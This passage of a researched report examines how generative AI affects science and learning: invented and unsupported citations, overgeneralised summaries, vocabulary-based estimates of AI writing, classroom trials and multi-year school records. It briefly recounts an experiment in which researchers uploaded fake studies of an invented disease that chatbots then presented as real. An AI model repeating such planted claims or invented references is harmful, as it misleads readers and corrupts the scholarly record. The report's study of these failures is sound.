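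The steepest rise in non-existent references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Topaz points to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers take to get from submission to publication, but that is too short to explain the gap and doesn't apply to preprints. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply references automatically.

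Newer models also invent fewer references. In a 2023 experiment, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of the citations in legal drafts, more than early GPT-4o models did.

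If the number of invented references rose while models improved, growing use or declining checking must have outweighed the improvement. There is some evidence of weak checking. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-formatted references without checking them.

### What archives and journals now do

In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if their papers contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. After the suspension, some will have to get their work through peer review before posting it, arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

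The number of papers makes enforcement harder. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited how many papers each author could submit, but it still received about 42,000 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

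Many journals now use software to screen references. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), an editor of *The Lancet* says the journal does this when a manuscript arrives and will reject a paper over invented references even after accepting it. She adds that current tools can't reliably spot the most realistic fakes.

Tools that check references also raise false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At that rate, a journal that checked 1,000 references, three of them invented, would get about 500 false alarms. Commercial tools may do better, but editors still need people to check what the software flags.

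Screening can work when organisers put in that effort. Badalova and Mayr report that the ACL 2026 conference found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. But there don't yet appear to be figures comparing arXiv before and after its new rule, and the most recent counts elsewhere are still rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at one computing-education conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The people who wrote those papers were using the chatbots of 2025, so any benefit from better models or stricter rules would show up later.

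Neither will remove the invented references already in print. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper that cited a non-existent *Nature* article and credited it to a co-founder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. A year later the journal still hadn't updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

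## How is research changing beyond its reference lists?

Software can check whether a cited work exists, but someone has to read the work to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that even a source that supports a claim may be too old or too weak for the reader's purpose. Counts of non-existent references don't measure either problem.

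### Real sources, unsupported claims

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present a program called SourceCheckup. It writes questions like those people post on medical forums, puts them to a chatbot, splits each answer into separate statements, and uses GPT-4 to compare each statement with the sources the chatbot gave. According to the team's account for Stanford HAI, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

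The team tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported. This is a strict standard, because an answer fails if a single statement lacks support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements lacked support and nearly half of the answers failed. An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, measles is contagious even if the linked page never mentions it.

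Newer models still cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

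These rates depend heavily on the method. Onweller and colleagues' software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may test sentences the citation was not meant to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark, which found that 78% to 94% of citations were accurate.

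Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a test in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. Problems appeared in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5 and about 29% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications. In 77% of the errors, a valid PubMed number led to a different article. Some of these references may name the right paper but give the wrong number, but a reader who follows the number still can't check the claim.

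All these tests examine what chatbots write, which authors may correct before they publish. Long before 2022, researchers also cited papers for claims that weren't in them. To measure a change in the scientific record, someone would have to draw random citations from papers published before and after chatbots spread, and have readers check them without knowing the dates. No such study seems to exist yet.

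### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also distort a study without getting any single fact wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- A finding about particular patients becomes a general statement, such as "the drug is effective".
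- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

In one example, the original study found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, most of whom were already on other treatment. A model's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

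The table shows the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for the same 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, without having tested it, that the request may have backfired in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does. Most of the newer models also overgeneralised more than the older ones, perhaps because tuning for helpfulness favours confident, widely applicable answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another possible reason, finding that language models rated general scientific conclusions higher than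 laypeople and experts did.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, but the difference in percentages is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might exaggerate more than they did. The count of broad conclusions also includes some harmless changes, such as turning "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats into "does not significantly increase" them.

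Later results are mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers about cancer research papers, although they left things out. But *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response mentioned that there were no randomised trials.

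Combining many sources may be harder than summarising one. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested the main conclusions of AI-written research reports. One program searched the cited documents for support, and another searched for exceptions and contrary findings. The paper scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, and counts a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, the share of misleading conclusions was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the most careful in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so a model that summarises one paper faithfully may not do as well with many. The scores compare AI systems only with one another, and human reviewers might also score badly if a program searched their sources for exceptions.

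### Following one false item

Researchers can sometimes follow a single error from its source, as with "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. ZME Science traces it to errors in scanning two papers from the 1950s, and Abel (2025), in *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI*, also attributes it to a botched translation. The phrase then got into the training data of language models, according to Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*.

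A Russian chemist spotted the nonsense phrase in a published paper, and a Google Scholar search then found nearly two dozen articles containing it or a close variant, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The journal retracted the paper he spotted, but the publisher Elsevier defended the phrase's use in another. Chatbots may not have written all of these articles. Investigators treat such phrases as a sign of paper mills, and a mistranslation can produce one without any AI.

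Bixonimania, the invented disease, is easier to trace because every mention of it had to come from one planned experiment. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, according to Futurism. A paper in the journal *Cureus* then cited one of the fakes as evidence of an emerging condition, AI Central reports, and the journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The fake studies are now offline too. One of them stated "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine, so the *Cureus* authors can't have read the studies closely.

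Invented authors can be traced similarly, because language models asked to make up a scientist tend to reuse the same few names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that one version of Claude gave the name "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its replies to such requests. They searched scholarly databases for this and other names that models often invent, and noticed two journals that don't seem to exist. They then looked for those journals on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with an account can post a paper and get a permanent identifier for it.

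Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 fake records. The stated publication dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but the identifier service's timestamps showed that 99% of the records were from March or April 2026. The most frequent author, Elena Vasquez, had 77 papers, only about 5% of the total, so the proof of fabrication comes from the journals and dates rather than from her name. In May 2026 the identifiers were still active, but the search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the records, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers had begun to cite them. Corrections elsewhere have been piecemeal. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that one company that sold AI-generated medical research removed a founder called Elena Vasquez from its website after a journalist wrote about it.

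People could trace these three items because each has an unusual name or phrase that a text search can find. More ordinary errors, such as a dropped qualification, have no such marker. These cases therefore show that errors can pass from chatbots or training data into scholarly records, but not how often ordinary errors do.

### Estimating how many papers used AI

Changes in how often certain words appear can also show how widely scientists use AI to write. In 2023 and 2024, "delve" began to appear suspiciously often in papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, looked for such changes in 14 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts.

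The reasoning resembles the excess over baseline in the audits of references. Suppose that, on earlier trends, 20% of this year's abstracts should contain at least one word from a list that chatbots favour, and that 30% do. The excess is 10 percentage points, so AI probably helped to write at least 10% of the abstracts. The true share is higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts contain none of the words and others would have contained one anyway. If q is the expected share, p the observed share and s the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain a listed word, the proportion written with AI is

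a = (p − q) / (s − q).

If s is 60%, a is 10/40, or 25%. But nobody knows s, which is why the method gives a minimum.

It also gets less reliable with time. Once "delve" became a joke, authors had a reason to delete it, and developers can change a model's style. If s falls to 40% while AI still helps with a quarter of abstracts, the excess shrinks from 10 points to 5, and AI use appears to have halved. The method can also overestimate AI use, because people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its vocabulary. The invented names have the same weakness. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in only 6% to 10% of replies from the newest Claude models that Brzozowski and Chung tested. Researchers can update their lists of words, but the further they get from 2022, the less certain they can be about what people would have written without chatbots.

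### Writing quality as a signal

A high share of AI-assisted papers isn't evidence of damage, since many authors only want help with their English. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, the study by Kusumegi and colleagues behind the disputed output figures, also examined whether good writing still indicates good research. It measured prose complexity by sentence and word length. Among manuscripts without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted manuscripts, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

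This doesn't show that AI made the research worse, because authors with weaker results may use AI more, and publication within about 18 months is a rough measure of quality. But it suggests that editors have lost a quick way to sort manuscripts just as submissions are rising. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for an unknown researcher to correct a famous one.

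In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler, especially in work by researchers from non-English-speaking settings. The team thinks this may help those researchers publish but make science harder for the public to read.

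### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

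To measure the range of subjects, the researchers had a language model give each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how far samples of AI papers and other papers spread across this space. The AI papers clustered around subjects with plentiful data.

Most of this evidence isn't about chatbots, because "AI" here includes decades of older methods, such as software that classifies images. Hao and colleagues call their results for language models preliminary. They also compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't, rather than science before and after AI. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the narrower range of those papers doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share any specialised method, such as electron microscopy, might cluster in the same way.

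Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of the opposite. After scientists began to write with AI, they were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, people who reached arXiv through Bing also opened books more often, compared with people who came from Google. However, *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* cites a study in which references suggested by a language model favoured famous papers even more than references chosen by human authors did. Both could be true if scientists use chatbots to search widely and then choose for themselves. The results also don't contradict Hao and colleagues, because scientists can read more widely while their field as a whole studies fewer questions.

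### Where checks are cheap

AI can also make science more accurate, most clearly in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and proof checkers verified some of the proofs. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it rejects a faulty argument even if the argument is fluent. People still have to confirm that the statement in the checker's language is the one they wanted to prove, but that is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

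People are also using AI to find errors in published work, as in the Lancet audit. Shin and colleagues tested an automated checker on 270 references from their cardiology reviews. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty references and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. The free tool in Badalova and Mayr's test wrongly flagged far more, half of the sound references, but Shin and colleagues' checker has been tested only on cardiology.

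| What needs checking | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Whether a cited work exists | Search databases | Whether the work supports the claim |
| Whether a source supports a claim | Read it, perhaps with a model's help | Mistakes in the source itself |
| A statistical analysis | Rerun it on the original data | Faulty or invented data |
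| A medical or psychological experiment | Repeat it with new participants | Real differences between the two groups |
| A historical interpretation | Compare it with the documents and other experts' readings | Assumptions that the experts share |

The first four checks are getting easier as AI improves, but repeating an experiment still takes months or years. In the earlier model, the stock of errors depends on how fast new ones arrive and how fast people correct them. In mathematics, AI can speed up both new claims and corrections. In medicine or psychology, it may speed up new claims much more than corrections, so any lasting damage is more likely to build up there.

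### Retractions and replications as slow indicators

Retraction rates are hard to use as a measure of such damage because they depend on both the number of bad papers and the effort people make to find them. Suppose journals publish 1,000 seriously flawed papers a year and retract 50 of them. If better software helps them find twice as many, retractions rise to 100 even though the research is no worse and the published record is cleaner. Retractions could also fall because editors are overwhelmed.

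Replication rates avoid this problem if researchers choose the studies at random and repeat them whether or not anyone has complained. But this would be expensive. Researchers would need to repeat about 385 studies from before chatbots spread and 385 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the replication rate from 60% to 50%. They would also have to allow for changes in sample sizes and research topics. Even then, the results would come years after the papers were published.

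Another indicator, which would take less work to measure, is how long journals take to correct errors that are easy to confirm. Researchers could list the invented references published each year and record what share the journals had corrected within twelve months. Following each year's papers for the same length of time would show whether correction is getting faster or slower. The Lancet audit's figure for uncorrected papers can't show this because it mixes papers of very different ages.

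## What do classroom trials show about learning with chatbots?

A student can hand in better work while learning less, so coursework is a poor measure of slow damage. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96% on a take-home exam, although the professor had banned AI. The professor then held the final exam in person, and the average was 49%. The final may have been harder, but the 96% was probably not a good measure of what the students knew.

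A score earned with a chatbot's help measures what the student and the chatbot can do together. To measure what the student can do alone, researchers need an unaided test, and preferably a second one after a delay, because people soon forget much of what they have just read. Suppose one group scores 70 on the day of the lesson and 50 a month later, while another scores 65 and then 60. The second group remembers more after a month, but researchers who tested only on the day would rank the first group higher.

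### Plain and guarded chatbots in Turkish schools

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *PNAS* in 2025, reports the best-known trial. Nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three grades, and students then took an exam without AI.

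During practice, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the control group and the GPT Tutor group did 127% better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the control group. If the control group had averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. The GPT Tutor group avoided most of this loss, but its lead in practice did not carry over to the exam.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with GPT Base often copied its answers, including wrong ones, and misjudged how much they had learned. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students can copy from them just as easily.

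### A test one week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They let about half of the students, chosen at random, use AI, and 68% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and 205 students returned about a week later for another test and essay, also without AI.

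In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised scores on the first test by about 7 percentage points, from a control average of 56%. A week later, the advantage was 5.1 points in one version of the paper and 3.9 points in another, where it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The later test is probably fairer, because students with access to AI broke the rules more often during the first test and nobody broke them during the second.

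The researchers also grouped the AI users by their chat logs. The table gives each group's lead over the control group in standard deviations.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | Essay written with AI allowed | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
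| To do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays with it but had no advantage a week later. There were only about six of them, though, and they chose how to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in motivation or ability. The other version of the paper put 32% of users in this group, which shows how much the result depends on the way researchers classify conversations.

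Experiments that randomise how people use the same tool provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes identified six. In four, steering learners towards hints, explanations or their own notes raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no clear gain.

### Better homework, unchanged exams

GPTutor, a system for a university discrete mathematics course, has guardrails of this kind. Its chatbot gives hints but not answers, and a separate tool comments on students' attempted proofs. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 students to get access after their first midterm exam and 78 after their second.

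While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.7 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, it scored 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported statistics imply a 95% range from a loss of about five points to a gain of less than one, so the trial can't rule out moderate harm. Students could also use other resources for homework, so if many in the control group were already asking ChatGPT, the trial compared two kinds of AI help.

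Once everyone had access, students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm. Chen and colleagues warn against attributing this to the chatbot, because students who were already struggling may have asked it for more help.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone

In the most encouraging large trial, Google and its partner Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning mode with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers used it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with objectives their teacher had set, followed structured prompts and discussed the work as a class. Deming describes the gains over ordinary lessons as "huge".

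This shows that a chatbot can be part of very effective teaching, but not how much of the gain came from the chatbot, because the lessons also added pair work and a new plan. A third group with the same lesson plan, but printed worksheets instead of the chatbot, would help separate the chatbot's effect from that of the other changes. Google also has a commercial interest in the result, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

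### When the tutor is wrong

Unlike these trials, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the chatbot made mistakes. The researchers built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and made planned factual errors. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems.

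Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that people who encountered chatbot errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. On average, those who encountered errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting one. Many participants checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. Participants with less prior knowledge also had larger drops in their scores.

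The size of the drop shouldn't be applied to a whole course. The researchers made each error relevant to the topic people were studying, whereas a real chatbot's mistakes would be rarer and more scattered. The design was quasi-experimental, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. The scores come from practice problems, so they don't measure whether anyone still believed the errors a month later.

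In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners 12 maths problems and randomly assigned them to get no feedback, or AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always right gained significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Feedback that was wrong half the time produced no significant gain.

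Steinbach and colleagues think that people whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors and worked harder to make sense of the feedback. These people did spend more time on the problems than people without feedback, and were more confused. If that explanation is right, occasional errors could be worse than constant ones, because learners would have less reason to be suspicious. But each group had only about 63 people, so the odd pattern may be partly due to chance, and no group had an error rate nearly as low as a good chatbot's.

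Warning learners that a chatbot or tutoring program may be wrong changes how they use it, but it is less clear that this improves learning. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) told some pupils at a Tokyo school that their maths tutoring software could make mistakes, although it was programmed to make none. Those pupils asked for about 1.1 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for pupils who weren't warned, but made about as many errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and some people may have stopped using the good answers too.

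Another option is to have a person check the chatbot's answers before students see them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports errors in a model's feedback on 25 of 38 tasks in a mock statistics exam, even though instructors had supplied the correct answers. Some errors were obvious, such as rejecting "0.30 euros" when the answer was 30 cents, but others could have misled students unnoticed. In a British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed every message from Google's LearnLM model before pupils saw it. When tutors rewrote a message, they typically changed only a few words. Pupils corrected their mistakes about as often as those taught by human tutors alone, and more often than those given a pre-written hint. This is good evidence for supervised tutoring, but almost nobody who uses a chatbot at home has that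 supervision.

### What the reviews add

In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers relevant to schools. Only 52, up from 20 in their March edition, provided strong evidence of cause and effect, and 42 of the 52 concerned AI tools for students. They found that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, but neither use improved learning consistently. Some gains lasted between three days and a week, but the review found no evidence on whether gains last much longer.

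Deming is more optimistic. He read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He has changed his mind since January 2026, when he had found only a few good studies and they convinced him that AI without guidelines harmed learning.

A count like this gives a one-hour experiment on fifty people the same weight as an eight-week trial in dozens of classrooms. His collection also covers feedback and writing, so a positive result may not always mean a higher score on an unaided test. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies he could confirm had registered their plans in advance. Nine (64%) were positive, almost the same as the 65% overall. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because nine out of 14 is compatible with a true share from about 35% to 87%.

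Other summaries of the research are much less reliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of the papers and found serious flaws in their methods. In one of the pooled studies, nursing students who had three hours a week of AI-supported teaching did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured anxiety instead of learning. O'Neill also found hallucinated references.

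Researchers had cited the 14 papers more than 3,000 times. A larger re-analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, covered 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Published research has therefore presented the claim that AI helps students learn with far more confidence than the evidence justified.

### Why some trials find gains and others losses

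The Turkish trial fits the common explanation that specially designed tutors help while ordinary chatbots harm, but Contractor and Reyes found a gain with an ordinary chatbot. Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that gave encouragement and hints first. Withholding answers isn't enough on its own, and GPT Tutor also had guidance from teachers, which may have mattered more.

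The kind of learning may explain more of the difference. Someone reading about carbon capture for the first time can learn a lot from a clear explanation. People need practice to learn to solve equations or write code, and they miss that practice when a chatbot does the exercise for them. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant and then scored substantially worse on an unaided test. The pattern is tentative because the trials also differ in age group, model and length.

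Results also depend on what the control group gets. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up equations. Explanations that AI tailored to each person's mistake were no more effective than a good generic explanation, while a chatbot that guided people with questions did help. The tailored explanations might have looked effective in a trial that compared them with no explanation.

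*Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), the study behind many headlines about harm, deserves little weight here. It measured the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. With 18 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Only 18 people in total returned for the final session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it. Weaker brain activity during a task also doesn't measure lasting skill, since using a calculator might weaken it too.

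### What short trials leave out

Most of these trials lasted between an hour and a few months. Some studies of records covering two or more years of unrestricted use report losses, and the two sets of findings can both be right. More than 80% of Middlebury students already used AI before Contractor and Reyes began their trial, so it, like a short deactivation trial, couldn't detect lasting damage from earlier use.

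Researchers also tend to fix conditions that students normally control. At Middlebury, students put away their phones, earned money for correct answers and spent about 33 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI. At home, a student might finish sooner and do something else. If AI helps her learn 10% more per minute but she studies for 40 minutes instead of 60, she learns as much as she would have in 44 minutes without it, about a quarter less than in the full hour. Contractor and Reyes say that their results don't imply that widespread use will raise learning overall.

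A trial that gives chatbots to some pupils also leaves most of their surroundings unchanged. Teachers still set work for a class in which many pupils don't have the tool, and classmates can still explain things to one another. If everyone used chatbots for years, teachers might set easier homework or redesign it so that pupils learned more.

Teachers' own use of AI can affect pupils too. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Turkey an AI tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they seldom revised. Their pupils became less motivated, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores didn't change significantly overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results. As in the earlier worksheet example, a trial that randomised only pupils' access to chatbots would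 have missed these effects.

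## What do school and university records show over several years?

School records cover the years that classroom trials leave out, but researchers first have to find out which pupils used chatbots and when they started.

### A county in central China

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used 30 months of data, ending in June 2025, on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in one Chinese county. Pupils sat monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, and a digital platform recorded their homework scores and the time between opening an assignment and handing it in. The records cover only a pupil's current school, so only the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 have data for all 30 months.

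In June 2025 the local education bureau asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their AI apps before answering. The share of pupils who reported using it rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80%, with faster growth in September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

The researchers used a difference-in-differences method. For example, if a pupil started using AI in October 2024, they compared the change in her scores since September with the change over the same months among pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. This avoids comparing new users with earlier ones. Before adoption, the two groups' average exam scores differed by about 0.2% and moved in parallel.

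Six to ten months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and they spent 30% less time on each assignment, down from 64 minutes to about 45. But their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Most of that loss came in the first six months, and then it levelled off.

The pupils also took two provincial exams that determine which high school and college they attend, the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9 and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. Across all users, scores were about 7% lower, because most had started more recently. Strömberg and colleagues explain that monthly exams test recent material, while entrance exams cover several years of work, much of which recent adopters had learned without AI. If so, a trial that lasts one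 term would miss most of the damage to entrance exam scores.

The evidence for this delay is weaker than the evidence from monthly exams. Everyone sat these entrance exams in June 2025, so pupils with two years of use had all started by mid-2023, and early starters may have lost more for other reasons. The monthly exams from that June partly ease this concern, because early starters did not lose much more on them than pupils with six months of use.

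| Group | Change in monthly exam scores after 6–10 months |
|---|---|
| Used AI for up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| Used AI for 5 hours a week or more | −30% |
| Social sciences | −27% |
| Science and maths | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7–9 | −24% |
| Grades 10–12 | −17% |
| Boys | −21.6% |
| Girls | −18.4% |
| Top third of pupils before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third of pupils before AI | −16% |

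Boys reported more hours of AI use, which accounts for most of the difference between boys and girls.

Pupils who rushed their homework did much worse in exams. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing much of the work. The other users took about as long as non-users, got higher homework scores than them and did about as well in exams, though they hadn't been stronger pupils before. This fits *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the trial in which students spent the same time on a task with or without AI and those with access learned slightly more. But the slower pupils may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn from a chatbot, so making every pupil spend an hour on homework might not restore their scores.

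### How large is a 20% fall?

The 20% is a share of the average score, so if the average mark is 70, the loss is 14 marks. A 20% loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 8th. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this extraordinarily large for education research and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

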